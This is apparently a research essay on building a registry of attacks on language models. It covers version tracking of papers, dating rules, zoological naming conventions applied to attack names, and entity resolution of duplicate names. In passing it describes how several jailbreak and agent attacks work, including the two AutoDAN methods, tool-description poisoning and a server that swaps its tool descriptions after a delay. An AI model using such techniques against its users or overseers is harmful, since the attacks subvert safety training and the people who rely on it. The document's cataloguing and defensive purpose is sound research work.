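A paper's title may change again when a journal or conference publishes it. *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* compares VulMine with GPTFuzzer, citing a 2023 preprint for GPTFuzzer. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper called "LLM-Fuzzer", which shares three authors with the preprint. It appears to be the preprint's published version, with a new title and a new name for the tool.

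Publishers can record such connections in the data they register with each DOI. DataCite, one of the agencies that register DOIs, sets out its terms for them in *Connecting different versions, formats and more with Related Identifiers*. The preprint's record uses IsVersionOf to point to the published paper, and the published paper's record uses HasVersion to point back. If both are present, a program can find either document from the other.

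Links between preprints and their published journal articles are often missing. Crossref, a DOI registration agency, wrote software to find the missing links and ran it on all the preprints in its database. Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* reports 627,000 links. On a test set, 99% of the links the software proposed were correct (precision), and it found 95% of the true links (recall). If those rates held for the whole database, about 6,000 of the reported links would be wrong and about 33,000 true links would be missing.

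Those are good results, and Crossref was right to favour precision, because a wrong link hides one paper behind another, while a missing link leaves a duplicate that somebody may notice later. But the results don't transfer directly to research on AI attacks. arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, so the database Crossref searched doesn't include arXiv preprints. Crossref also looked for journal articles, while much AI security research is published in conference proceedings.

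COMET's July 2025 dataset proposes links from arXiv papers to their published versions, each with a confidence score from 0.85 to 1. The Crossref (2026) dataset also includes a score, and it records separately whether the preprint's publisher, the journal's publisher or both had registered the link. A registry of attacks should likewise record whether a publisher has confirmed a link, because such a link deserves more trust than one that a program has guessed.

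Some matches between preprints and published papers need a person to check them. *PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025) uses DOIs and the similarity of titles and authors to sort more than 145,000 bioRxiv preprints into published papers, papers that exist only as preprints, and a "gray zone" of uncertain cases. Two annotators independently checked a sample from the gray zone so that others could evaluate the automatic matching. An attack registry would have far fewer papers, so its maintainers could check every uncertain match by hand.

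### Blog posts, talks and code

Attacks on agents often appear in a blog post before any paper. Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits both announced the tool-description attack that way. A company can rewrite a post without changing its address or date, or delete it when it redesigns its website. Promptfoo has moved the entry for 2405.13068 to a new address, though the entry's identifier, e13bc97d, stayed the same.

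The earlier page for that entry also gave a publication date of 1 May 2024. That date can't be exact, because the paper's arXiv number puts it about 13,000 papers into the month. Three related entries are also dated the first of a month, so Promptfoo's database probably stores only the month and fills in the day. An error of a few weeks rarely matters, but a database that stores only months could not show that Invariant Labs published before Trail of Bits.

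References to papers in blog posts also need checking. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, has a post on logit-gap steering that directs readers to arXiv 2406.11717, but the correct paper, by Li and Liu, is 2506.24056. A dead-link checker would miss the mistake because the wrong number belongs to a real paper. Comparing dates would reveal it, because 2406 means June 2024, a year before Li and Liu posted their work.

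For a post, the cataloguer should save the page and ask a public web archive to store a copy, so that other people have a dated version to check. For a talk, the cataloguer should record the event's name, the date, the slides and, if there is a recording, the minute at which the speaker describes the attack. If the speaker later publishes a write-up, the cataloguer should give it a separate record, since people tend to add and correct things when they write up a talk.

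Code repositories have fixed versions, but people seldom cite them. Git, the system that most repositories use, gives every saved state a code called a commit hash. A link that includes the hash leads to that state, while an ordinary link shows the newest files. The owner can still delete the repository, so the registry needs its own copy or one in an archive such as Zenodo, which numbers the versions of each deposit. Crossref lets publishers link an article to its software, using separate terms for software the research produced and software it only refers to. The same distinction would help a registry tell an attack's original code from somebody else's copy.

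A malicious server is the hardest source to record. The Deadbugz server changed its descriptions after a delay, so an archive of only its first response would make it look safe. The record has to include the later descriptions and the steps that produced them. The registry should restrict access to any copy that still works as an attack.

### What to store

The registry should keep a separate record for each version of a source it relies on. The examples below are for the second version of Li and Liu's paper.

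| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | arXiv 2506.24056 | Counting a retitled paper twice |
| Exact version | v2 | Reading new wording into an old citation |
| Date of that version, and how precise it is | 1 May 2026, exact to the day | Treating a month as its first day |
| Date seen | The day the cataloguer read it | Assuming that an undated page never changed |
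| Title in that version | Logit-Gap Steering: A Forward-Pass Diagnostic for Alignment Robustness | Missing citations of other titles |
| Name used in that version | Logit-gap steering | Losing a name that the authors later drop |
| Archived copy | The PDF and a checksum | Losing the evidence if the source disappears |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

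Cataloguers should copy the name exactly, including apparent errors. If they correct "Vulner" to "VulMine" without noting the change, a later reader who searches for the misprint will find nothing. If they decide that two names mean the same technique, they should record that decision and who made it in a separate field, so that others can reverse it without changing the copied names.

This takes a few minutes per source, much less than reconstructing the history afterwards. If time is short, the exact version and the archived copy matter most, because a cataloguer can recover the title, the attack's name and usually the date from them.

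### Which date counts

Registries also need to decide which date establishes who described a technique first. The date of first posting is easy to verify, at least on arXiv, and needs no judgement. But the first posting may only announce the attack. A company might name an attack in a talk abstract and withhold the method for months while vendors fix their products. Until it publishes the method, nobody can tell whether another attack is the same one.

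The alternative is to use the date of the first complete description, meaning the first public version with enough detail for another researcher to recognise the technique. This rule prevents people from claiming a name with a teaser. However, a researcher who waits for vendors to fix a problem could lose priority to someone who publishes everything immediately. People may also disagree about how much detail is enough. Zoologists face a similar problem in naming and exclude preliminary versions altogether, which would be too strict for a field that does so much of its work in preprints.

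The registry should store both the date an attack was first posted and the date it was first completely described. The first posting is the fairer basis for credit, provided the later description confirms it was the same attack. The first complete description should fix what the name means, because it is the earliest text that anyone can compare with a new report. For most arXiv papers the two dates will be the same.

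Each name needs a date separate from the technique's. If the comparison of versions confirms that JailMine and VulMine are one technique, it dates from May 2024 under either name. The name VulMine dates only from the version that introduced it, so a search for it in earlier reports would find nothing, even if their writers knew the attack well.

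## Fixing what a name refers to: the rules of zoology

Zoologists have had written rules for competing names since 1842, when a committee that included Charles Darwin presented a set to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Scientists in different countries were describing new animals independently, so many species had several names. The current rules are the fourth edition of the International Code of Zoological Nomenclature. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) administers them.

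The Code governs names and leaves classification to scientists. Zoologists argue in journals, using evidence, about whether two populations of snakes are one species or two. Once a zoologist has settled on an answer, the Code determines which name each species must have. ICZN's *Introduction* makes this separation of naming from classification the first principle, and under ICZN's *Preamble* no provision "restricts the freedom of taxonomic thought or actions". Taxonomy is the science of classifying organisms, and a taxon is any group that taxonomists recognise, such as a species or genus.

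An AI registry could divide the work the same way. It would fix which attack "line jumping" refers to, and cataloguers could still disagree about whether that attack is a kind of tool poisoning.

### Available names and valid names

Under the Code, a name is available if its author published it in the required way, and valid if it is the correct name for a taxon. A taxon may have several available names, but only one of them is valid. Zoologists keep the others on record in case a later reclassification makes one of them valid. An alias field in a registry would keep "line jumping" and "JailMine" on record for the same reason.

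Since 2000, anyone publishing a new species name has had to say that the name is new and choose a type specimen, the animal or set of animals to which the name stays attached. For a preserved specimen, they must also state which collection will hold it.

ICZN accepted online publication only in 2012. Under ICZN's *Post-print publication amendments to the International Code of Zoological Nomenclature* (2020), an electronic work issued after 2011 counts as published if it meets three main conditions:

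- The work states its date of publication.
- Someone registered it beforehand in ZooBank, ICZN's online register, and the work contains evidence of this, such as the registration number.
- The ZooBank entry names an organisation other than the publisher that intends to archive the work permanently.

Under the ICZN, a paper can still count despite a small error, such as omitting the last digit of its registration number, but not if its author registered it just after publication. A publisher that reissues a work with corrections must register the new edition separately. Preliminary online versions and conference abstracts do not count as published.

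Excluding preprints would not suit AI security, but the link between paper and register is worth copying. If authors obtained an identifier before posting a paper and printed it in the text, cataloguers could match later versions and citations to the right entry.

Making this voluntary at first would be wise. In the 1990s ICZN proposed compulsory registration for all new animal names. The draft drew almost 800 pages of comments from some 500 sources, and ICZN dropped the idea because too many zoologists objected. Works printed on paper still need no registration.

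### How a type settles a name

A type specimen stays the same even when scientists revise the definition of a species. Under ICZN's *Article 61. Principle of Typification*, a zoologist first decides which animals belong to a species and then looks for type specimens among them. If the group contains one type, the species takes that type's name. If it contains several, the species normally takes the oldest available name. If somebody later splits the species, each part takes its name from the types within it, and a part with no type needs a new name.

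How firmly two names are synonyms also depends on their types. Names with the same type are objective synonyms, and no reclassification can separate them. If the types differ, the names are synonyms only in the view of zoologists who place both types in one taxon, and they are called subjective synonyms. Gmelin named a rosella parrot *elegans* in 1788, and Gould named another *flaveolus* in 1837 from a different type. Zoologists now place both parrots in one species, *Platycercus elegans*, but as separate subspecies, and at that level both names are valid.

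"Tool poisoning" and "line jumping" would be subjective synonyms because they have different reference examples. The natural one for "tool poisoning" is Invariant Labs' test with the adding tool, and for "line jumping" it is Trail of Bits' description of a made-up operating system. A cataloguer who thinks the difference in timing matters could separate them again, and both would already have names. "JailMine" and "VulMine" may be objective synonyms, if the early and late versions of the paper report the same experiment. A registry should record whether synonyms are subjective or objective, because users may reasonably reject a merge that rests on opinion.

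A type does not settle how broad a name is. Invariant Labs' test is tool poisoning in both the company's narrow sense and OWASP's broad one, so it cannot show which sense is correct. A registry would still need written definitions and notes on borderline cases, like those MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026.

### What could serve as a type for an attack

A prompt is the easiest type specimen to store. For a handwritten attack, such as a hostile tool description, the text is nearly the whole technique. But a prompt would be a poor type specimen for a search procedure such as GCG, because other procedures can produce the same suffix.

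Zoologists face a similar problem with burrows, nests and footprints. ICZN's *Article 72. General provisions* doesn't allow the work of a living species to be the type for any name established after 1930. Fossil traces can still have their own names, which don't compete with the names of the animals that made them. In 1966 Krebs linked fossil footprints, named *Chirotherium* in 1835, to a reptile named *Ticinosuchus* in 1965. The reptile kept its newer name. A registry could similarly give a well-known adversarial suffix its own entry, with a name that doesn't compete with the name of the procedure.

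A code commit records the procedure exactly, but a repository often contains several methods. The code alone doesn't show that the attack ever worked, and it may behave differently with other settings or a newer model.

A logged run is the best candidate for the reference example. It records the model and its version, the settings, the input, the agent's tool calls and the result of a single event. The registry should keep the prompt and the commit with the log so that others can repeat the run. If the log contains several attempts, the cataloguer should mark one as the reference example, as the ICZN advises zoologists to do when a microscope slide holds several animals. A description of the run in a paper is not enough. Similarly, when an author bases a species name on a picture, the type is the animal shown, not the picture.

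Some attacks leave no log, perhaps because a malicious server went offline before anyone recorded it. The ICZN's amendments include advice for the rare author who names a species without preserving a specimen. The author should explain why, describe the attempts to obtain one, consult specialists, and provide detailed images, measurements or DNA sequences. A registry could accept screenshots and saved server responses under similar conditions, and label the entry as having no log.

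Many papers show several examples of an attack without singling one out. In zoology, when a species was described from several specimens in this way, a later author may choose one as the reference specimen, or lectotype, but has to say so expressly. Writing "lectotype hereby designated" is enough, but a bare label reading "lectotype: specimen X" is not. A cataloguer who picks a reference example for such a paper should likewise record the choice and sign it.

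Museums must also take care of types, and the ICZN recommends that they publish lists of them and make them available for study. A registry could not make its logs fully available, because a complete log may work as instructions for the attack. It could publish a description and a checksum, and give the log only to researchers it has vetted.

### Priority and ties

Under ICZN's *Article 23. Principle of Priority*, the valid name of a taxon is normally the oldest available one. No one, including the person who coined it, can reject it because it fits poorly. Under this rule, "prompt injection" would stay despite the complaint that it misleads people, and the researchers who replaced "JailMine" with "VulMine" would have to return to "JailMine".

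Two names for the same species sometimes have the same publication date, so dates cannot determine which takes precedence. Linnaeus, for example, named the snowy owl both *Strix scandiaca* and *Strix nyctea* in the same work of 1758. ICZN's *Article 24. Precedence between simultaneously published names, spellings or acts* leaves the choice to the First Reviser, the first author who cites both names in a published work and chooses between them. Lönnberg chose *scandiaca* in 1931, and later authors have to follow that choice. If someone discovers that one name was published first, the First Reviser's choice no longer applies.

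The same rule covers a name that its author spelled in two ways. A cataloguer could choose "VulMine" over "Vulner" once, with a note, so that later readers would not have to. The rule would also help where a database gives only the month of publication, since the choice would hold until somebody found the exact dates.

### Two attacks called AutoDAN

In October 2023, two research groups posted papers on different jailbreak methods, both called AutoDAN. Liu and co-workers' method starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and repeatedly recombines and rewrites them, keeping the versions that work best. Zhu and co-workers' method builds a prompt one token at a time, using the model's gradients to find tokens that help break its safety training and read naturally. Liu's paper appeared about three weeks earlier.

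ICZN's *Article 52. Principle of Homonymy* forbids two taxa from sharing a name and normally gives the name to the taxon that had it first. Liu's method would therefore keep the name. Under ICZN's *Article 60. Replacement of junior homonyms*, Zhu's method would take its oldest usable synonym or, if it had none, a new name with its own author and date.

Strictly, neither preprint would count as published under the 2012 amendment. Liu's paper would still come first, because it was published as a conference paper in May 2024 and Zhu's in October 2024.

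However, renaming Zhu's method now would cause trouble, because three years of papers already report results for "AutoDAN" and readers could not tell from a new name which method each paper tested. The ICZN covers a comparable case in zoology, where two species names in current use turn out to be homonyms but zoologists have kept the species in different genera since 1899. An author who discovers this must not simply replace the younger name. The case goes to the Commission, and both names stay in use until it rules.

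A registry should give the two methods separate identifiers and list them as "AutoDAN (Liu 2023)" and "AutoDAN (Zhu 2023)". Zoologists also add an author and a year when they need to be exact. ICZN's *Article 53. Definitions of homonymy* distinguishes *Noctua* Linnaeus, 1758, a genus of moths, from *Noctua* Gmelin, 1771, a genus of birds. A search for plain "AutoDAN" should return both attacks. If it returned only Liu's because Liu has priority, readers would attribute some of Zhu's results to Liu's method.

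The ban on homonyms applies only to animal names, so an animal can share its name with a plant. A registry also needs a limit like this. It would have to distinguish the two meanings of "shadowing" in attacks on agents, but it could ignore the programming term for a variable that hides another of the same name.

### When a younger name wins

Strict priority can do damage. A zoologist who finds a forgotten description from 1800 could overturn a name that everybody has used for decades. ICZN therefore requires zoologists to keep the younger name when both of these conditions hold:

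1. Nobody has used the older name as a valid name since 1899.
2. At least 25 works by at least 10 authors have used the younger name as valid in the past 50 years, and those works span at least 10 years.

The ICZN illustrates the rule with two invented species, *Aus wus* Jones, 1800 and *Aus xus* Schmidt, 1940. Suppose a zoologist decides in 2026 that they are the same animal and counts how often other authors have used each name. The usage figures below are also invented.

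| Use of *Aus wus* since 1899 | Use of *Aus xus* since 1976 | Name with precedence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 works by 14 authors, 1988 to 2021 | *Aus xus* |
| A 1923 list of synonyms mentions it | The same | *Aus xus*, because mere listings do not count |
| A 1923 monograph uses it as the valid name | The same | *Aus wus* |
| None | 31 works by 14 authors, 2018 to 2025 | *Aus wus*, because the works span only seven years |
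| None | 31 works by 8 authors, 1988 to 2021 | *Aus wus*, because there are too few authors |

To keep *Aus xus*, the zoologist has to publish both names together, state that the younger one is valid under this article, and give the evidence of its use. They must also state that, as far as they know, nobody has used *Aus wus* as a valid name since 1899. In the last three cases, a zoologist who thinks that *Aus wus* would cause confusion can ask the Commission for a ruling, and *Aus xus* stays in use while the case is open. If somebody later shows that the two are separate species, each goes back to its own name.

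No attack on language models could pass this test yet. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, so even its use cannot span 10 years before September 2032. The required number of authors is too easy to reach, because a single AI paper can have ten.

A registry could keep the structure of the test and change the thresholds. It might prefer the younger name if nobody has used the older one as an attack's main name for a year, and if at least 10 works by five groups with no authors in common have used the younger one in the past two years, which is a long time in a field growing this fast. Those works should span at least six months, so that a burst of news coverage would not be enough to displace the older name. These figures are a guess, so the maintainers should try them on names whose history they know before adopting them.

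They should also decide what counts as using a name. The ICZN does not count bare listings, and a registry could exclude papers that only mention an attack in a survey of related work. Otherwise one widely copied list of citations could determine which name is kept. Product pages should not count either, or a company could promote its own term by publishing ten of them.

These rules matter less for a registry than for zoology. Zoologists use an animal's name to find everything written about it, so each change of name breaks links to the older literature. A registry's identifiers preserve those links, so it can let researchers rename their own attack, which the Code forbids, and keep "JailMine" as an alias of "VulMine". The rules on types and homonyms remain essential, because an identifier is of little use if people disagree about which attack it refers to.

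### A flood of names

The Code does not require peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *A Few Bad Scientists Are Threatening to Topple Taxonomy* quotes Doug Yanega, a member of the Commission, as saying that someone can print a description in a basement and everyone who follows the Code has to accept it.

Raymond Hoser, an Australian who studies reptiles, has used this freedom on a large scale. According to Smithsonian magazine, Hoser named three-quarters of all new genera and subgenera of snakes between 2000 and 2012, and more than 800 taxa in all. Many of the names appeared in the *Australasian Journal of Herpetology*. Rhodin, Kaiser and colleagues (2015) point out in *Comment on Spracklandus Hoser, 2009 (Reptilia, Serpentes, ELAPIDAE)* that Hoser writes, edits and publishes this journal alone. Hoser told the magazine that about 100 of the snake genera came from looking at phylogenetic trees,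 diagrams of how animals are related. Critics object that other researchers had done the work behind the trees and were still gathering evidence before naming the groups. Hoser replied that there are many unnamed animals and that the differences between them are often obvious.

Denzer and Kaiser (2023) call this practice "nomenclatural harvesting" and consider it harder to undo than naming without evidence. Zoologists can usually show that a species named without evidence is the same as a known one and treat its name as a synonym, but a harvested name refers to a real group that somebody else has documented.

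In 2013 a group of herpetologists, who study reptiles and amphibians, began a campaign to ignore Hoser's names and publish replacements. The Australian Society of Herpetologists recommended treating names from the journal as unavailable. The official name for a genus of African spitting cobras is Hoser's *Spracklandus*, but most researchers write *Afronaja*.

The boycott worked. *Confronting taxonomic vandalism in biology* (2021) counts 59 cases in which researchers had replaced such names. It found 1,087 uses of the replacements and one use of the boycotted names. Leaders of the boycott wrote the paper, but others can check the count against the literature.

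The campaign also had drawbacks. Scott Thomson, one of its supporters, warned that a patient who gives a hospital the name *Spracklandus* might get the wrong antivenom, though Smithsonian magazine reports no such case. Rhodin and colleagues describe actual confusion over rattlesnakes. The Brazilian Society of Herpetology adopted three genera that Hoser had revived without presenting new data, and some authors then used those names while others kept the old name.

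The herpetologists were breaking the Code, because an individual can never set its rules aside, as ICZN's *Explanatory Note* states. Only the Commission can do so. ICZN's *Article 78. Powers and duties of the Commission* gives it the "plenary power" to suspend almost any provision in a particular case. The Commission publishes each ruling as an Opinion, which sets no precedent for other cases.

Hoser asked the Commission in 2013 to confirm that *Spracklandus* was available, arguing that the boycott had made names unstable. Rhodin and colleagues, a group of about 70, asked the Commission to use its plenary power to suppress the name and the whole journal.

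The Commission did neither. In ICZN's *Opinion 2468 (Case 3601)* (2021), it found no basis for regarding the name as unavailable or issues 1 to 24 of the journal as unpublished, and declined "to confirm what is obvious". It also ruled that it had no power to take the Code's ethical guidelines into account. Hoser was therefore right about the rules, but most herpetologists kept ignoring the names. Deprá (2025) still describes the problem as unsolved in *The "Kaiserian shortfall", fishes, and the regulation of taxonomy by the Code*.

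Similar cases occur outside reptiles. The Biologist's *Taxonomic trolling* reports that two snail specialists named more than 200 species and subspecies in self-published works between 2014 and 2019. Deprá found that one author described 93 of the 4,774 new freshwater fish species named worldwide from 2006 to 2024, about 2%, mostly in self-published papers. Peer review can miss errors too. Another author, publishing in a journal with little experience of fish, distinguished a new species partly by its lack of nasal bones after examining the bones of only one specimen. Deprá thinks the nasal bones had probably come off while the author was preparing the specimen.

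Deprá proposes that names should count only if they appear in journals on an approved list and come with a full account of how to recognise the species. An approved list would suit AI security badly, since important attacks often appear first in company blogs. It would be better to require evidence, with a registry refusing an identifier to any attack that lacks a reference example, regardless of who reported it or where. An example would not prove that the attack was important or new, but requiring one would stop people from reserving names for attacks they had only imagined.

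Harvesting needs a different remedy, because the attack behind a harvested name is real. A registry could record who discovered a technique separately from who named it. Willison made this distinction when he named prompt injection and credited someone else with discovering it. People would then gain little by rushing to name other researchers' findings. Separate credit will matter more if people start using AI to search papers for unnamed attacks and submit names in bulk.

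### Names, papers and accepted lists

A separate dispute concerned who should decide which species to recognise. Garnett and Christidis (2017) complained in *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation* that classification was in chaos. Conservation laws and budgets depend on lists of species, which taxonomists kept changing. Garnett and Christidis wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences to set up a commission that would make rules for defining species and review taxonomic papers for compliance.

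Many taxonomists objected. Jackson, Scherz and Zona (2017), in *Taxonomy is not beholden to its dependencies*, rejected the idea that taxonomy is a service that needs governance rather than a science in its own right. Thomson, Pyle and colleagues (2018), in *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation*, opposed any restriction on taxonomists' freedom and argued that the existing system was still coping with new knowledge. Critics also pointed out that the examples of chaos came from mammals and birds, which make up less than 1% of known biodiversity. Specialists in most other groups are still finding and describing species for the first time.

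In their reply, *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance*, Garnett and Christidis (2018) narrowed the proposal. They wanted experts to test a proposed species before it entered an accepted list, but did not want to stop anyone from publishing. They also warned that changing the naming rules to exclude people like Hoser could itself stifle research.

That distinction made agreement possible. Thomson and Pyle worked with their former opponents to write *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (Garnett, Christidis and colleagues, 2020). Under these principles, the people who govern the list do not govern names and must not limit academic freedom. They must explain their decisions and keep archived versions of the list. A later global survey, *Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system*, found surprisingly high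 agreement that such a list was needed.

In virology, the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses decides both which species exist and what to call them. Specialists submit a proposal, other specialists review it, and the committee's members vote. A new species has no official standing until they approve it. Under this system, a self-published name like *Spracklandus* could not become official, but researchers have to wait for a decision and may have to accept a classification they disagree with. The task is also smaller than in zoology, with roughly 16,000 virus species recognised by 2025 compared with well over a million named animal species.

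MITRE already runs ATLAS much as the committee runs virus taxonomy, deciding both which entries to include and where they belong in the hierarchy. That is reasonable for fewer than 200 techniques and sub-techniques. A committee could also review Iyer and colleagues' 2,521 attacks, but new attacks appear faster than a committee that votes once a year could approve them.

The layer beneath ATLAS would work better if it kept naming separate from classification. A cataloguer could issue an identifier as soon as an attack had a reference example, without first deciding whether it was a new technique or a variant of an old one. The registry could publish its decisions on synonyms and categories in a separate, dated list. Someone who disagreed with treating line jumping as tool poisoning could then ignore that entry and still use the same identifiers as everyone else.

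## Finding duplicate names across hundreds of papers

A reference example settles which attack a name refers to, but a registry's maintainers also have to find the other names for that attack. Most papers mention attacks only in passing, often under a shortened or altered name, so the maintainers must collect these mentions and decide which refer to the same attack. Computer scientists call this task entity resolution. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into three steps: narrowing down the pairs to compare, judging whether each pair matches, and combining the matches into groups.

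In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues published the largest attempt to merge duplicate names for attacks on language models. They extracted 6,366 mentions from 932 papers and merged them into 2,521 groups, each meant to hold one attack. GCG had 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN had 11 across 259. Their work shows how fragmented the names are, but not how many of the merges are correct.

### Extracting the mentions

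Iyer and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read each paper and list every named attack. For each one, it recorded a description, an example, whether the paper introduced the attack and, if not, the source it cited. They told the model to skip defences, broad categories such as "adversarial attacks", and attacks on a model's training. It found nothing to record in 69 papers, so the mentions come from the other 863.

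An expert then read 13 of the papers to check the lists. All 76 attacks that the model had extracted were in the papers, but it had missed nine, so it found 89.4% of the total. That figure may be a little high, because the expert saw the model's list before checking eight of the papers. The missed attacks were lesser known, such as FERRET and PoisonedRAG, even though the papers described them as fully as famous attacks. People most need a registry for obscure attacks, so a person or a second model should also go through each paper.

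Whole papers can be missing too. The 932 papers came from Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, which had 959 entries in July 2026 and has no published rules for which papers it includes. To test its coverage, Iyer and colleagues checked the reference list of an independent survey and found 26 papers that belonged in the database, but it contained only eight of them. Because the sample is small, the database's true coverage could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. The survey was about AI agents, so a registry of attacks on agents could not rely on this database alone.

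Iyer and colleagues point out that their taxonomy still covers the techniques in the 18 missing papers, because other papers cite them. That is a fair defence of the taxonomy's categories, but a registry entry needs the original description of the technique, and a passing citation can't replace it.

### Normalising names and narrowing the pairs

Normalising names removes trivial differences in spelling. Iyer and colleagues put names in lower case, replaced spaces with hyphens and deleted abbreviations in brackets. "Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)" becomes "greedy-coordinate-gradient", which matches other mentions of the full name. But the bracket was good evidence that "GCG" is a synonym, so a cataloguer should save the abbreviation as an alias before deleting it.

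The next problem is the number of possible pairs. A set of *n* mentions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 6,366 mentions have about 20.3 million. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a language model judge pairs costs about $450 per million and takes about two seconds per pair. Judging all 20.3 million pairs one at a time would cost roughly $9,100 and take 469 days.

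A well-funded project could pay that and run many comparisons at once. Errors are the bigger problem, because nearly all the pairs consist of two different attacks. If a matcher wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of those pairs, it would produce about 20,000 false links.

Narrowing, which computer scientists call blocking, avoids most of these comparisons. The program compares two mentions only if they have something in common, such as a similar name, a similar description or the same cited source. The cited source is especially useful for attacks, because papers that use different names for GCG will often cite the same original paper. But the recorded sources are not reliable enough to justify a merge. When Iyer and colleagues checked 100 of them, 72 were correct, 14 were ambiguous and 14 were wrong.

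A true pair lost at this stage never reaches the matcher, so searching in several different ways and pooling the results is safer. Pavani and colleagues found that adding more searches of the same kind helps only a little. On a set of music records, one search based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) missed 67 true pairs, and similar searches with other settings recovered 11 of them.

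### Scoring the pairs

The simplest matchers compare spelling. Python's SequenceMatcher, for example, counts the characters that two names share in the same order, doubles the count and divides by the combined length of the names. Identical names score 1. Iyer and colleagues used it with a cutoff of 0.75 at a later stage, when they matched attacks to categories. It would be a poor guide to merging, as these normalised names show:

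| Names | Same technique? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gcg, greedy-coordinate-gradient | Yes | 0.21 |
| jailmine, vulmine | Very probably | 0.67 |
| data-poisoning, tool-poisoning | No | 0.79 |
| autodan (Liu), autodan (Zhu), both written "autodan" | No | 1.00 |

These are deliberately hard cases, and SequenceMatcher does well on misprints and plurals. But no cutoff would sort these four pairs correctly.

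Matchers that use embeddings or language models can also compare descriptions, which is the only way to tell the two AutoDANs apart without their citations. Pavani and colleagues had a language model label a sample of pairs and then trained a smaller program on the labels, which cut the cost from $450 to $12 per million pairs. They tried three kinds of program on six datasets. Two of the kinds each did best on three datasets, so a registry should test several on its own data before choosing one.

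### Precision, recall and chains

Two measures show how good a grouping is. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs grouped by the program that belong together. Pairwise recall is the share of all pairs belonging together that the program grouped.

Suppose a program has to group seven mentions of "AutoDAN" by the method they refer to. Four refer to Liu's method and three to Zhu's, so there are nine true pairs (two mentions of the same method), six for Liu's and three for Zhu's.

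| Grouping | Pairs put together | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's four, Zhu's three | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Three of Liu's, one of Liu's alone, Zhu's three | 6 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| All seven together | 21 | 9 | 43% | 100% |

One wrong link can produce the last grouping. Suppose one mention of Liu's method is just the word "AutoDAN" in a results table, with no description or citation. A matcher may link it to full descriptions of both Liu's method and Zhu's, because nothing in the bare name contradicts either. Many programs group A with C whenever A matches B and B matches C, so they put all seven mentions together even though the matcher never compared the two full descriptions.

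Pavani and colleagues measured how much damage such chains do. They compared three ways of forming groups:

- **Best match only:** each record joins the group of its single best match.
- **All links:** the program follows every link, as in the AutoDAN example.
- **Checked merges:** before joining two groups, the program compares up to three typical records from each and refuses the merge if any pair fails.

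The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

| Dataset | Records | Best match only | All links | Checked merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (bibliographic records) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| MusicBrainz (music) | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (general records) | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

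Following all the links worked well on Cora but made the results for the two largest datasets worthless. Pavani and colleagues conclude that it is safe when precision starts above 0.9, but in their own results for settlements, precision started at 0.994 and F1 still fell. Checking merges is the better default for a registry, although on the music records even this did worse than keeping only the best match.

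Pairwise measures also give frequently mentioned attacks a lot of weight. Assuming one mention per paper, a program that wrongly joined GCG (376 papers) and AutoDAN (259 papers) would create 376 × 259 = 97,384 wrong pairs. Wrongly joining two attacks with one mention each would create only one. Either error produces one bad entry in a registry, so the registry should also report the share of groups that contain more than one attack.

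### Large groups attract false matches

Language models create another problem when a program adds mentions to a group one at a time. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models one to 16 records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. They checked the answers against official registration numbers.

When Claude Sonnet 5 was given one record of a company, it wrongly matched it with 0.5% of the new records from companies with similar names. When it was given 16 records, the rate was 24.5%. In six open models, the rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. All the models also accepted more of the true matches, but the open ones became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones. Most of the change came from a greater tendency to answer yes.

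One mistake also made another more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from a different company, then offered a model another record from that second company. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, accepted it 55% of the time, compared with 31% when all four records were correct.

The false match rate did not rise with group size for Czech and Bulgarian companies, whose records had a full address that usually identified the company. Nobody has run this test on attack names, but a mention with a description and a citation is probably like a record with a full address, while a bare name in a table is more like the French records. GCG's group would be especially at risk of false matches because it is large and many papers mention GCG only as a point of comparison.

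Comparing each new mention only with the reference example would keep the standard constant but miss more true matches. When Han and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B sort a stream of records into groups, it found 14% of the true pairs when they showed it only the first record of each group and 32% when they showed it up to 16. They recommend showing the model the larger set of records and using labelled examples to set a stricter threshold for a match. Compared with showing only the first record, this increased recall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 for five of the six open models, with no detectable loss of precision.

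A registry could let the program use whole groups to suggest matches, then have a person compare each suggestion with the reference example. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* gives the model the whole set of records to sort at once. That approach would still need review. In tests by Han and colleagues, models sorting larger sets this way missed more true matches.

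### What the published checks establish

After merging the mentions, Iyer and colleagues sorted the groups into a taxonomy with 507 narrow categories, called leaves. Exact name matches placed 2.1% of the groups, similar spelling placed 2.7%, and Gemini placed the other 95.2%. Experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's placements and judged 92% correct. This is their best-known accuracy figure, but it doesn't measure how accurately they merged the mentions.

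Even that figure depends on the reviewer. Two experts independently classified 115 of the attacks. One accepted 92% of the model's placements and the other only 72%. They chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks, and in most of their disagreements, one accepted the model's leaf while the other wanted a more specific one. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.70. This is close to the plain percentage because people rarely agree by chance when choosing among 507 leaves.

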